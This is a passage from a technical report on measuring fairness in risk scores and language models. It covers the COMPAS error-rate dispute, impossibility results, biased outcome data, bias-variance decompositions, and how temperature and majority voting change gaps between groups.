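ProPublica also argued that a higher score meant different things for the two races. COMPAS rated White reoffenders higher risk 2.23 times as often as White non-reoffenders, while the ratio for Black defendants was 1.61. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* concluded that a White defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. The precision figures contradict that conclusion, since 59% of White defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The ratio measures how much a higher score raises the odds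 of reoffending, and White defendants had lower odds to begin with.

Northpointe's other objections did less to weaken ProPublica's case. One was that counting medium scores as "higher risk" inflated the false positive rate. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as White ones to get such a score.

Differences in criminal records explain only some of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. They were still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge. These figures don't measure directional bias, because the study did not change the race on a file and score it again.

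Chouldechova also calculated how the gaps would affect sentences if a high rating always added time. Among non-reoffenders, the difference in average sentence equals the added time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high rating added 12 months, Black non-reoffenders would serve about 2.6 months more on average than White non-reoffenders. Among reoffenders, the gap in false negative rates would make the average sentence about 2.4 months longer for Black defendants. The effect would reverse if courts used high ratings to offer extra support, which is the intended use of some risk scores.

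### Why equal precision forces unequal errors

Chouldechova showed that Northpointe's figures made some version of ProPublica's finding unavoidable. The proof needs only counting. Let q be the prevalence, the share of a group that reoffends. The program correctly flags all of these people except the false negatives:

correct flags = q × (1 − false negative rate)

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so each correct flag comes with (1 − precision) ÷ precision false ones. Multiplying gives the number of false flags, and dividing by the share of people who do not reoffend, 1 − q, gives the false positive rate:

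false positive rate = q/(1 − q) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose a program's precision is 0.6 and its false negative rate is 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The program flags 325 of them and about 217 of the 500 others, for a false positive rate of 43%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The program flags 195 of them and 130 of the 700 others, for a false positive rate of 19%. The false positive rates differ by 25 points even though precision and false negative rates are equal. Accuracy also differs, at 61% in the first group and 76.5% in the second.

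Changing one group's cut-off to equalise error rates makes precision less equal. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a common cut-off gives two groups false positive rates of 26.7% and 9.3%, and false negative rates of 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's cut-off brings both of its error rates to about 27%, close to the first group's. But the formula implies that the second group's precision falls from 68.5% to about 54%, compared with 73.1% for the first.

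Chouldechova calculated that in Broward County, giving Black defendants the same precision and false positive rate as White defendants would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%. She suggests that unequal precision may sometimes be the better choice.

Which error rate matters most depends on how the decision is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, since a missed case gets no further check. For detention, it prioritizes equal false positive rates, because each false positive is a person held unnecessarily. A doctor who applies one cut-off to every patient needs a given score to mean the same risk in each group.

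### What the impossibility result leaves open

The result shows that two groups with different prevalence cannot have exactly the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate if the model makes both correct and false flags. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores at about the same time. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) gives perfect prediction and equal prevalence as the two exceptions to their theorem.

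The second exception applies to audits that change only the group label. Each file appears once under each label with the same recorded outcome, so prevalence is the same in every group. If a lender's model has unequal error rates in such a test, different repayment rates cannot be the cause.

Approximate equality is often still possible with real groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) calculated which combinations of rates are mathematically possible if groups may differ slightly. They found many that keep the differences between groups in precision and both error rates within 5 percentage points when prevalence differs by less than 20 points. They also derived an exact formula for the case where accuracy replaces precision. With a tolerance of 5 points and a prevalence difference of 20, the formula allows 75% of all possible pairs of false positive and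 false negative rates.

The difference in prevalence does not fully explain the size of the COMPAS gaps. At the same prevalences, the formula allows false positive rates of 27% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants, false negative rates of 55% and 50%, and precision of 63.5% and 58.5%. All three gaps are 5 percentage points or less. However, a program with these rates would miss many more Black reoffenders than COMPAS did.

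A real model may be unable to achieve a combination that the arithmetic allows. Bell and colleagues searched five real datasets for groups of people whom a model could select while keeping all three rates within tolerance. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where prevalence differed by 3.3 percentage points between the sexes, they found a suitable selection of every size they tried. For diabetes in Bangladesh, where it differed by 45 points, they found one only when selecting 5% to 10% of patients. But the search could use the recorded outcomes to choose people, and a model that has to predict those outcomes may not find the same selection.

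The formula also treats prevalence as fixed, although decisions can change behaviour and therefore prevalence. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who decide whether to comply with a rule partly because of how a classifier will treat them. Changing the rewards and penalties can equalise prevalence between the groups, which makes equal error rates and equal precision compatible. In some cases this requires higher stakes for one group than for the other, which is another form of unequal treatment.

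*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair. It also finds that approximate fairness is compatible with useful predictions.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

ProPublica counted new arrests because no record exists of who really reoffended. Chouldechova notes that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch reoffenders more often in one group than in another, error rates measured against arrests will be misleading.

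Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend. A program flags 300 of them and 150 of the other 600, so it treats the groups identically. Police catch 80% of the reoffenders in the first group and 40% in the second, whether or not the program flagged them:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True false positive rate | 25% | 25% |
| Measured false positive rate | 31% | 39% |
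| True precision | 67% | 67% |
| Measured precision | 53% | 27% |

The measured rates are wrong because a reoffender whom the program flags but the police never catch counts as a false positive. The second group has more of these people, so the program appears to treat it worse. If police in Broward County caught Black reoffenders more often than White ones, the true gap in false positive rates was probably larger than ProPublica's 21 points. Arrests of innocent people could hide more errors if the facts that raise a score also attract police attention.

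Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, challenge the claim that fairness makes predictions less accurate. They adjusted a model trained on the COMPAS data so that it rated Black and other defendants low risk at nearly equal rates. Measured accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for others. They argue that much of this loss is not real, because the model is departing from racially biased arrest data. Biased arrest data make the measured loss unreliable, but they do not establish that the true loss is small. The follow-up data also come from ProPublica's arrest records, so they cannot be used to test whether the adjusted model predicts actual crime better.

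One mortgage study used a lender's past decisions as the recorded outcomes. Adjusting the model reduced the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points, while false positives rose by 362%. A false positive in this study was an application that the model approved and the lender had refused, so the increase does not show that more borrowers would have defaulted.

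Ordinary data errors can distort the outcome too. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite Matias Barenstein's 2019 finding that ProPublica required two years of follow-up for people who did not reoffend, but not for those who did. Its data therefore contain too many reoffenders, which raises measured prevalence and precision. The false positive and false negative rates should change less, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

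In sentencing, a model that copies biased judges can look perfectly accurate. If judges give men 150 months and women 120 for equivalent crimes, a model that does the same has no measured errors for either sex but a directional bias of 30 months. Hu and colleagues found that model biases tend to mirror those of human judges, so this is a practical concern. An auditor can guard against this problem by reporting directional bias alongside the error gap, because measuring directional bias doesn't require recorded outcomes.

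Adjusting the outcome data does not reliably solve the problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled the records so that the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from an audit study.

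### The outcome of a changed file

Changing a label creates another difficulty. When an auditor edits a man's court file to describe a woman, the edited version has no real sentence of its own. Hu and colleagues compare the model's decisions on both versions with the man's real sentence.

One argument for judging both versions of a case by a single standard is that the right sentence should not depend on the defendant's sex. This works only for labels that the law treats as irrelevant. Hu and colleagues excluded some crimes for that reason, since a defendant's occupation, for example, can matter legally in a case about accepting bribes. The argument is weaker for a loan, where the outcome is what one borrower did, so the auditor has to assume that the borrower would have done the same under the other label.

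Even in sentencing, comparing relabeled files with their original outcomes can create an error gap when most files come from one group. Suppose the model copies judges who give men 150 months and women 120, and 90 of the 100 files are men's. With a woman's label, each man's file gets 120 months against a recorded 150, an error of 30. With a man's label, each woman's file also has an error of 30. Averaged over all 100 files, the error is 27 months under the woman's label and 3 under the man's. If half the files were women's, both averages would be 15. An auditor can check for this by calculating the errors separately for files that were originally men's and women's.

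Using only the original files avoids borrowed outcomes, but the groups' cases then differ, and their prevalence may differ too, as in the COMPAS dispute. A third option is to use tasks where the right answer is known for both versions. In *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) use sentences where a model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. If a doctor gives a nurse a present because it is "his" or "her" birthday, the pronoun refers to the nurse either way. Their dataset contains 31,756 sentences about pairs of occupations, some with a clear answer and others deliberately ambiguous.

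They also found that counting errors can miss a difference in the model's confidence. A model may correctly choose the nurse for both pronouns but be almost certain for "her" and only slightly favour the nurse for "his". Its error rates are equal if it always picks the most likely answer. If it draws answers at random according to their probabilities, as language models often do, it will make more mistakes with "his".

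## How the three quantities determine one another

A model that samples its answers makes more mistakes about people for whom it assigns a lower probability to the right answer. Inconsistency can therefore produce unequal errors, and so can directional bias. A standard formula for squared error shows how much each contributes.

Suppose the recorded sentence in one case is 150 months, and a model gives 160 months in half its runs and 200 in the other half. Its average answer is 180, so its mean error is 30 months, and every run is 20 months from that average. The squared errors are 10² and 50², which average 1,300. Adding 30² and 20² gives the same number:

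expected squared error = (mean error)² + variance between runs

The formula works because each run's error is the mean error plus the difference between that run's answer and the average answer. Squaring this sum also produces a cross term, but it averages to zero over the runs because the differences do.

Statisticians usually apply this formula to a model they retrain many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied it to repeated runs of one fixed model, which is also the auditor's situation. They collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in a science test and averaged the answer probabilities over sets of up to 32. Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. In the sentencing example, averaging four runs would cut the variance from 400 to 100, but the sentences would still be 30 months too long on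 average.

A wrong recorded outcome changes the squared mean error but not the variance. If the judge gave 150 months but should have given 120, the squared mean error is 3,600 instead of 900, and the variance is still 400.

### The yes/no version

For a loan, let y be 1 if the right decision is to approve and 0 if it is to refuse. The squared error of a run is 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the expected squared error is simply the error rate:

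error rate = (p − y)² + p(1 − p) = |p − y|

For a good loan, the middle expression is (1 − p)² + p(1 − p), which simplifies to 1 − p, the probability of refusal. For a bad loan, it is p² + p(1 − p), which simplifies to p. The term p(1 − p) is half the rerun disagreement.

Reducing disagreement between runs can increase errors. If a model approves a good loan in 20% of runs, its error rate is 80%, of which 16 points are variance. A lender who follows the majority of five runs will approve that loan only 6% of the time, so the error rate rises to 94%. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) use a formula for error that adds the rate of departures from the majority decision when the majority is right and subtracts it when the majority is wrong. A lender can't average approvals and refusals, but prison terms can be averaged without this risk, because the average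 of several runs has the same expected value as one run.

### Subtracting one group's errors from another's

To compare groups, the auditor averages the formula over each group's cases. The mean error can differ from case to case, so the first term splits again:

group's expected squared error = (average error)² + variance of mean errors between cases + average variance between runs

For the three loan models, the parts are as follows, in percentage points:

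| | Error rate | Squared average error | Variance between cases | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, either label | 20 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Model B, either label | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Model C, men | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Model C, women | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Model C's 20-point error gap comes entirely from variance between cases. Its wrongful refusals and approvals of women cancel out in the average error but not when the errors are squared. Model B's average errors for men and women are equal in size but opposite in sign, so its directional bias creates no gap in error rates.

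Chen and colleagues average each group's error and then subtract, as this report does, but they add a term for noise, meaning differences in outcome that no model could predict from the file. For example, two applicants with identical files may differ in whether they repay. If one group's outcomes are noisier, no model can have equal errors for both groups unless it gets more information or predicts less well than the file allows. With one outcome per file, an auditor can't separate this noise from the model's mean error.

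A gap in bias between groups calls for a model flexible enough to fit both, a gap in variance for more training examples, and a gap in noise for new facts about the people concerned. In hospital records, the researchers found that the accuracy of predicted deaths among cancer patients differed by up to 20% between groups. They measured variance between models trained on different samples, and *self-consistency*, a measure in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), is also based on differences between models' predictions. When the variance is instead between runs of one model, averaging the runs is cheaper than collecting more data.

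### Unequal errors from inconsistency alone

Suppose the recorded term is always 150 months. A model gives every man 150, but gives each woman 90, 150 or 210 with equal probability. The average sentence is 150 for both sexes, so the model has no directional bias. But the mean absolute error is zero for men and 40 months for women. The expected squared error is zero for men and 2,400 for women, and the whole difference is variance between runs. Averaging three runs for each woman would reduce her mean absolute error to about 22 months.

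Absolute error can also fail to reflect inconsistency at all. If the women's sentences were changed to 190, 250 and 310 months and every man's to 250, the mean absolute error would be 100 months for both sexes, although a woman's sentence could vary by 120 months between runs. All the answers are too long, so a run that is 60 months worse than average offsets one that is 60 months better. Mean squared error still differs, at 12,400 for women and 10,000 for men. Hu and colleagues used absolute error, so inconsistency between runs affects their measure only in cases where some answers are longer than the real term and others are shorter.

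With yes/no decisions, the probability of a yes determines how inconsistent the model is. Consider a model that reviews loan files, half of which are good loans. It is always right when the applicant is labelled a man and right in 70% of runs when the applicant is labelled a woman. It approves 50% of loans under either label. Two runs on the same file never disagree under the man's label and disagree 42% of the time under the woman's, and the error rates are zero and 30%. With a woman's label, each good loan is 30 points less likely to be approved and each bad loan 30 points more likely. These differences cancel in the overall approval rate, so it shows no directional bias even though the label affects every file.

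### When both versions share one recorded outcome

An auditor who changes only the label compares both versions with the same recorded outcome. This ties the error gap to the directional bias. Suppose a model gives 120 months to the man's version of a case and 110 to the woman's:

| Recorded term | Error, man's version | Error, woman's version | Error gap, woman minus man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 60 | 50 | −10 |
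| 115 months | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 180 months | 60 | 70 | +10 |

The directional bias is −10 months in every row. When both sentences are too long, the error gap equals the bias, and when both are too short, the gap is the same size with the opposite sign. A model that nearly always overshoots will therefore show nearly the same gap in directional bias and imbalanced inaccuracy. For example, if both sentences are too long in 90% of cases and too short in the rest, and the woman's label takes 10 months off every sentence, the average error gap is −8 months.

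The models that Hu and colleagues tested may have been in this position. The models' mean percentage error was 219%, and a sentence that is too short can be off by at most 100%, so some of the predicted sentences must have been far too long. The researchers conclude that the models were generally much harsher than the judges, but a mean percentage doesn't establish how often they were harsher, because a few cases with very short real terms can dominate it. Still, the positive correlation they report between bias and imbalanced inaccuracy may be partly a result of how the two are calculated.

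One check is to subtract the model's average overshoot from every sentence, under both labels, and recalculate the errors. In the first row of the table, the average overshoot is 55 months, so the corrected sentences are 65 and 55 months, each 5 months from the recorded term. An error gap that remains after this correction is better evidence that the model is less precise about one group.

For yes/no decisions, the connection is exact. An extra approval corrects an error if the loan is good and creates one if the loan is bad. Measuring each effect as the woman's figure minus the man's gives:

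directional bias = share of good loans × bias on good loans + share of bad loans × bias on bad loans

error gap = share of bad loans × bias on bad loans − share of good loans × bias on good loans

Model B has a bias of −20 points on both good and bad loans, which gives a directional bias of −20 and an error gap of zero. Model C has a bias of −20 on good loans and +20 on bad ones, which gives no directional bias and an error gap of 20. In a test of this kind, the separate biases for good and bad loans already give the gaps in false negative and false positive rates. The overall figures can also duplicate each other, as they do in sentencing. If 90% of loans are good and labelling an applicant as a woman lowers every approval probability by 10 points, the directional bias is −10 and the error gap is +8.

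### The Bias-Volatility Framework

Some researchers have tried to put bias and inconsistency on one scale instead of reporting them separately. Liu, Yang and colleagues did this for gender stereotypes about occupations in *Bias and Volatility* (2024). They took sentence patterns such as "The … said that …" from 10,000 Wikipedia articles, put an occupation in the first gap, and calculated the probability a model gave to male and to female words in the second.

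The stereotype score, s, is the model's probability for a gender divided by an unbiased model's probability, minus one. With two genders and an unbiased probability of 0.5, a model that gives 0.6 to male words has a score of 0.2 towards men. For each occupation, the framework then defines:

total risk = average of |s| over the sentences

bias risk = |average of s|

volatility risk = total risk − bias risk

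Averaging over occupations gives the model's overall figures. With more than two categories, the largest positive score replaces |s|. Volatility risk can't be negative, because the average of the absolute values of a set of numbers is never smaller than the absolute value of their average.

Yang compares two invented models in *Interpretation of the Math Terms in Prejudice Volatility Framework*. One always gives a group a probability of 0.6, while the other gives it 0.5, 0.35 and 0.65 in three contexts. Both have a total risk of 0.2. The first model's risk is all bias, while the second's is all volatility because its scores of 0, −0.3 and 0.3 average to zero.

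Liu and colleagues applied the framework to 12 language models, most of them small and now old. Bias made up most of the total in every one. These three show the range:

| Model | Total risk | Bias risk | Volatility risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.8703 | 0.8691 | 0.0012 |
| ALBERT | 0.3287 | 0.2531 | 0.0756 |
| BERT | 0.3049 | 0.3018 | 0.0031 |

ALBERT had the lowest bias risk of the 12 models, but BERT had the lowest total risk, so ranking the models by bias alone would have made ALBERT the fairest instead of BERT.

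In further tests, bias risk and volatility risk moved in opposite directions. Larger GPT-type models tended to have more bias risk and less volatility risk, and so did Llama 2 after training on toxic text. The chat versions of Llama 2, whose training included human feedback, had less bias risk and more volatility risk than the base versions. The researchers suggest that this training corrects prejudice without teaching the model the principle of equality, which leaves its behaviour capricious.

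The definitions may explain these results without any change in how much the models vary. With two genders, volatility risk is above zero only if the stereotype changes direction between sentences. Suppose a model's score is always 0.3 above or 0.3 below its average, equally often:

| Average score | Total risk | Bias risk | Volatility risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
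| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The scores vary by the same amount in each row, yet the volatility risk falls from 0.3 to zero. Training that only moved the average closer to zero would raise the volatility risk again. The standard deviation of the scores would show whether the chat models had really become more variable.

"Volatility" here also means variation between sentences, which is closer to sensitivity to wording than to disagreement between reruns. The framework compares each model with an even split between genders, not with recorded outcomes, so it can't detect imbalanced inaccuracy.

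### Yang's four components

*Malice, inequality, instability, or ignorance?* (Yang, 2025), a later theoretical master's thesis by one of the framework's authors, divides the total risk of discrimination more finely, into bias, disparity, sensitivity and uncertainty. It uses the law of total variance, under which the variance of a set of results equals the variance between group averages plus the average variance within groups. Applying the law again within each group separates variation between contexts from variation between runs.

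The same steps work for squared error in sentencing. Let the recorded term be 150 months and let a model give men 160 and women 180 on average, with equal numbers of each. The wording of the prompt moves every sentence up or down by 20 months, and the random draw moves it up or down by another 30:

| Component | Yang's definition | In the example | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Systematic global error | The overall average is 20 months too long | 20² = 400 |
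| Disparity | Variance between groups | Each sex is 10 months from the overall average | 10² = 100 |
| Sensitivity | Variance between contexts | Wording moves the sentence by 20 months | 20² = 400 |
| Uncertainty | Variance from random draws | Runs differ from their average by 30 months | 30² = 900 |
| Total | | | 1,800 |

Yang uses "bias" in the statistical sense, to mean the average error over everyone. Directional bias, which is 20 months here, falls under disparity. With two groups of equal size, disparity is a quarter of the squared directional bias.

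Imbalanced inaccuracy is not one of the four components. Yang adds a separate diagnosis for each group. In this example, calculating the error separately for each sex gives an expected squared error of 10² + 400 + 900 = 1,400 for men and 30² + 400 + 900 = 2,200 for women. The wording and the random draws each contribute the same amount to both totals, so the gap of 800 comes entirely from the mean errors.

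### One total or separate measures

Yang argues that a single fairness score mixes up different kinds of failure. Splitting a total into components avoids some of that problem, because the components have the same units and an auditor can rank them. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that this is possible without recorded outcomes. They asked models 20 factual questions in three framings each, such as with a tip or a threat, and ran every version 20 times. They divided the entropy of the answers into a part associated with the framing and a part that remained within each framing. Where answers varied appreciably, the part within framings was several times larger. An auditor could replace the framings with group labels, but could not tell from the entropy which group the label favoured.

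Expressing one component of error as a share of the total creates a problem, because the share also depends on the total. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of a model's error that is due to variance. They found that it rose as models reasoned for longer, and that on hard questions it was often higher for larger models than for smaller ones. Graham and colleagues object that error-incoherence mostly tracks accuracy. They scored two invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question. Eight right answers and one wrong one gave an error-incoherence of 1.000, while eight identical wrong answers and one right one gave 0.125. Error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number that are wrong. As a model improves, the divisor shrinks, so error-incoherence can rise even if the answers become more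 consistent.

Graham and colleagues found this pattern in the original study's data. On the hardest fifth of a general-knowledge test, error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest. But rerun disagreement and three other measures of inconsistency fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three model families they examined.

Hägele and colleagues report similar results with two other error formulas, one of them based on squared error. But squared error has the same weakness for yes/no decisions. If p is the probability of the right decision on a good loan, the share of the error due to variance is p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p), which equals p. If a model is right about one group's good loans in 90% of runs and another's in 60%, the variance shares are therefore 90% and 60%. This makes the first group's decisions look more erratic, although their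 rerun disagreement is 18%, compared with 48% for the second group.

Keeping the components as amounts avoids this distortion, but adding them up still treats them as interchangeable. In the sentencing example, averaging nine runs would cut the uncertainty from 900 to 100 and the total from 1,800 to 1,000. Giving men and women the same average sentence would cut the original total by only 100. A developer who worked only to lower the total would therefore average the runs first, which would leave women's sentences 20 months longer than men's on average. The total would also be the same if men received the longer sentences, because squaring removes the sign.

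## When more consistent decisions become more or less biased

Averaging the prison terms from several runs on one case reduces the variation between runs but leaves the directional bias unchanged. For yes/no decisions, however, lowering the temperature or following a majority vote pushes each decision probability towards 0 or 1, which can widen or narrow the gap between two groups.

### The same scores at different temperatures

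Suppose a model gives its decision in one word. Its score for a file is the logarithm of the odds of approval, so a score of zero means a 50% chance, and at temperature 0 the model approves every file above that cut-off. Temperature T divides the score by T:

approval probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score/T))

Now suppose a file scores +0.2 with a man's label and −0.2 with a woman's:

| Temperature | Approvals, man / woman | Gap | Rerun disagreement |
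|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% / 45% | 10 points | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% / 40% | 20 points | 48% |
| 0.1 | 88% / 12% | 76 points | 21% |
| 0 | 100% / 0% | 100 points | 0% |

At temperature 1, the model's decision is close to 50/50 for either applicant. At temperature 0, its decisions are fully consistent, and the applicant's sex alone determines them. The sex label moves the score by 0.4 in every row, so the model's underlying preference stays the same.

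Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect if the model approves the man's version 90% of the time and the woman's 80% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the rates are 99% and 94%, which halves the gap, and at temperature 0 the model always approves both.

More consistent decisions therefore widen the gap when the groups fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, and narrow it when both are far from the cut-off on the same side. If both are close to the cut-off on the same side, the gap widens before it closes. For example, if the groups' approval rates are 65% and 55% at temperature 1, the 10-point gap grows to 22 points at temperature 0.2 and disappears at temperature 0.

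### The same probabilities after a vote

Majority voting has a similar effect. These are the results of replacing a single run with the majority of 11:

| Single run, man / woman | Majority of 11 | Gap before and after | Average rerun disagreement before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% / 45% | 63% / 37% | 10 → 27 points | 50% → 46% |
| 65% / 55% | 85% / 63% | 10 → 22 points | 48% → 36% |
| 90% / 80% | nearly 100% / 99% | 10 → 1 point | 25% → 1% |

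In the top row, eleven times the computation barely reduces the disagreement and nearly triples the gap.

A vote of n runs, with n odd, multiplies a small gap by about n × C × [p(1 − p)]^((n − 1)/2), where C is the number of ways to choose half of the other n − 1 runs. For three runs, the multiplier is 6p(1 − p), which is 1.5 when p is 50% and falls below 1, narrowing the gap, when p is under 21% or over 79%. For five runs, the multiplier is 1.9 when p is 50%, and the gap widens when p is between 24% and 76%. For eleven runs, the multiplier is 2.7 when p is 50%, and the gap widens when p is between 29% and 71%.

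Bellibatlu and colleagues give the same warning about their medical agent. Voting across five runs removed 39% of the agent's disagreement, but they did not test how voting affected differences between patient groups.

### Averages over many files

An audit usually covers many files, most of them far from the cut-off. Suppose 1,000 files have scores spread evenly from −5 to +5, and a man's label adds 0.2 to each score while a woman's subtracts 0.2. At temperature 0, the label changes the decision only for the 4% of files within 0.2 of the cut-off, so the directional bias is 4 points. At temperature 1, the label shifts the approval probability by up to 10 points near the cut-off and by almost nothing at the extremes. The average shift is again about 4 points, but rerun disagreement rises from zero to about 20%.

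The same bias lowers many women's chance of a loan by a few percentage points at temperature 1, but removes a few women's chance entirely at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 increases the average loss only if files cluster around the cut-off, and reduces it if few files lie there.

Tests on language models have mostly found only small changes in average bias when answers become more or less consistent. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on 500 survey questions, with cues that the person asking was on the political left or right, and measured how much each model's answers differed between the two. At temperature 0, this difference was within about 0.02 units of its value at temperature 1 for every model, and in most cases it was slightly larger. There was little inconsistency to remove, because the models usually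 gave the same answer in all four runs at temperature 1. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) tested the opposite change, from deterministic answers to repeated sampling at temperature 0.7, and the main disparities between groups remained.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) had two models predict how 10,912 survey respondents had voted in three US presidential elections, using profiles with facts such as age, education and ideology. Majority voting did not help much here either, as taking the majority of five runs did not significantly change the largest error for any racial group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents, so a majority vote could change very few of its predictions. It underestimated the Democratic share among men by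 8.5 to 10.6 points and predicted a gap between men and women about three times the reported one.

Llama 3.1 8B varied more, and at least one of its five runs differed from the majority for 10% to 16% of respondents. Qi and colleagues compared its majority predictions with a plain average of the five runs, which keeps a 3–2 split as 60% instead of rounding it to 100%. The largest error for any group changed by at most 1.4 points, in no consistent direction. Most of the model's mistakes recurred in nearly every run.

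Another test came close to the extreme case in the temperature example. When the profile for the 2020 election stated only a voter's sex, Claude gave the same answer in all 20 repetitions, assigning all men to one candidate and all women to the other. The predicted gap was 100 points, 18 times the reported gap of about 5.5 points.

### When the software favours the likelier option

Settings other than temperature can have a similar effect. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several at each step, in no fixed order. One such model, LLaDA, draws a candidate word for every blank and by default keeps those with the highest probability. If "he" has a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, LLaDA is less likely to keep a "she" it has drawn than a "he".

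In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) derived the size of this effect. After the temperature has adjusted the odds between two options, the rule for keeping words multiplies those odds in favour of the more likely one. For LLaDA the multiplier was about 2.3, enough to lower an option's probability from 40% to 22%. Raising the temperature to 1.3 did not undo this effect.

The order in which the model filled the blanks caused a separate bias. Filling in its most confident predictions early tended to create a context that suggested a man. In stories where the model's probabilities were balanced between the sexes, the share of male main characters rose from 55% when the model wrote one token per step to 80% when it wrote four.

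Che and colleagues removed both effects by choosing the character's sex at random before the model wrote anything else. The choice can follow the model's own probabilities or a set target. With a 50–50 target, the stories came within 1.4 points of it. This works even if the rest of the text is generated without randomness, so a developer can keep the variety that matters for fairness and remove the rest.

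### Peer reviews that look neutral

Taking the most likely answer can also hide a bias. *Justice in Judgment* (Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025), an audit published in the proceedings of the computational-linguistics conference ACL in 2026, had nine models review 252 machine-learning papers. It changed only the author's name and university on each paper. Every review ended with a rating from 1 to 10.

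The researchers recorded the rating in two ways. The "hard" rating is the whole number the model finds most likely. The "soft" rating, which they could calculate for seven of the models, is the average of all ten possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. They then compared the ratings of the same paper under eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones. For papers that the conference had accepted, the results for four of the models were:

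| Model | Hard rating: higher-ranked wins / lower-ranked wins / tie | Soft rating: higher-ranked wins / lower-ranked wins / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4% / 2% / 94% | 69% / 27% / 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2% / 1% / 97% | 57% / 28% / 16% |
| Mistral Small | 14% / 6% / 81% | 65% / 30% / 5% |
| QwQ 32B | 23% / 10% / 68% | 50% / 30% / 21% |

Ministral's hard ratings suggest almost no preference between universities, but its soft ratings favour the higher-ranked university in more than two-thirds of comparisons. Differences between male and female names were smaller, and their direction varied between models.

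Vasu and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make models behave well has masked a preference without removing it. Rounding is a simpler explanation. Suppose a model gives a paper a 6 with probability 0.60 and a 7 with probability 0.40, and an affiliation with a famous university changes these to 0.55 and 0.45. The soft rating rises from 6.40 to 6.45, but the hard rating is 6 both times. Rounding would hide such small shifts in any model, whatever its training.

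The soft ratings also exaggerate the contrast. The researchers rounded them to two decimal places, so a lead of 0.01 counts as a win. Excluding ties, the higher-ranked university won 74% of Ministral's hard comparisons and 72% of its soft ones. The soft ratings reveal many more differences, but these do not favour higher-ranked universities any more often.

A small shift in rating can change the decision on a paper close to the acceptance threshold. The researchers set a threshold for each model using its ratings of papers with no author details. Among the papers that Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had rejected, 17% rose above the threshold after a higher-ranked university was added, compared with 10% for a lower-ranked university. Among the papers it had accepted, 10% fell below the threshold with a higher-ranked university and 17% with a lower-ranked one.

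### Ensembles that can decline to decide

Researchers had already found the same problem in classifiers retrained on slightly different data. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper and colleagues trained 101 versions of each classifier and measured self-consistency, the probability that two versions agree about a person. For classifiers trained on the COMPAS data, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7. Nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, the level expected from coin tosses, so their predictions depended on which version was used.

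Their remedy was an ensemble, a group of classifiers that vote. It follows the majority only if self-consistency is at least 0.75, which requires 87 of the 101 versions to agree. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the decision to some other process. In a two-stage version, each of the 101 voters is itself an ensemble, so the voters agree more often and abstentions are rarer. These were the reported error rates for the people about whom the ensembles made a prediction:

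| Data and error | Single classifiers | Ensemble that abstains | Two-stage ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes, false negatives, women / men | 5.3% / 11.6% | 3.5% / 7.6% | 4.9% / 10.7% |
| New York mortgages, false negatives, Hispanic / other | 10.1% / 9.4% | 3.3% / 2.2% | 8.0% / 5.8% |
| COMPAS data, false positives, non-White / White | 14.7% / 12.6% | 11.4% / 8.4% | 12.9% / 11.1% |

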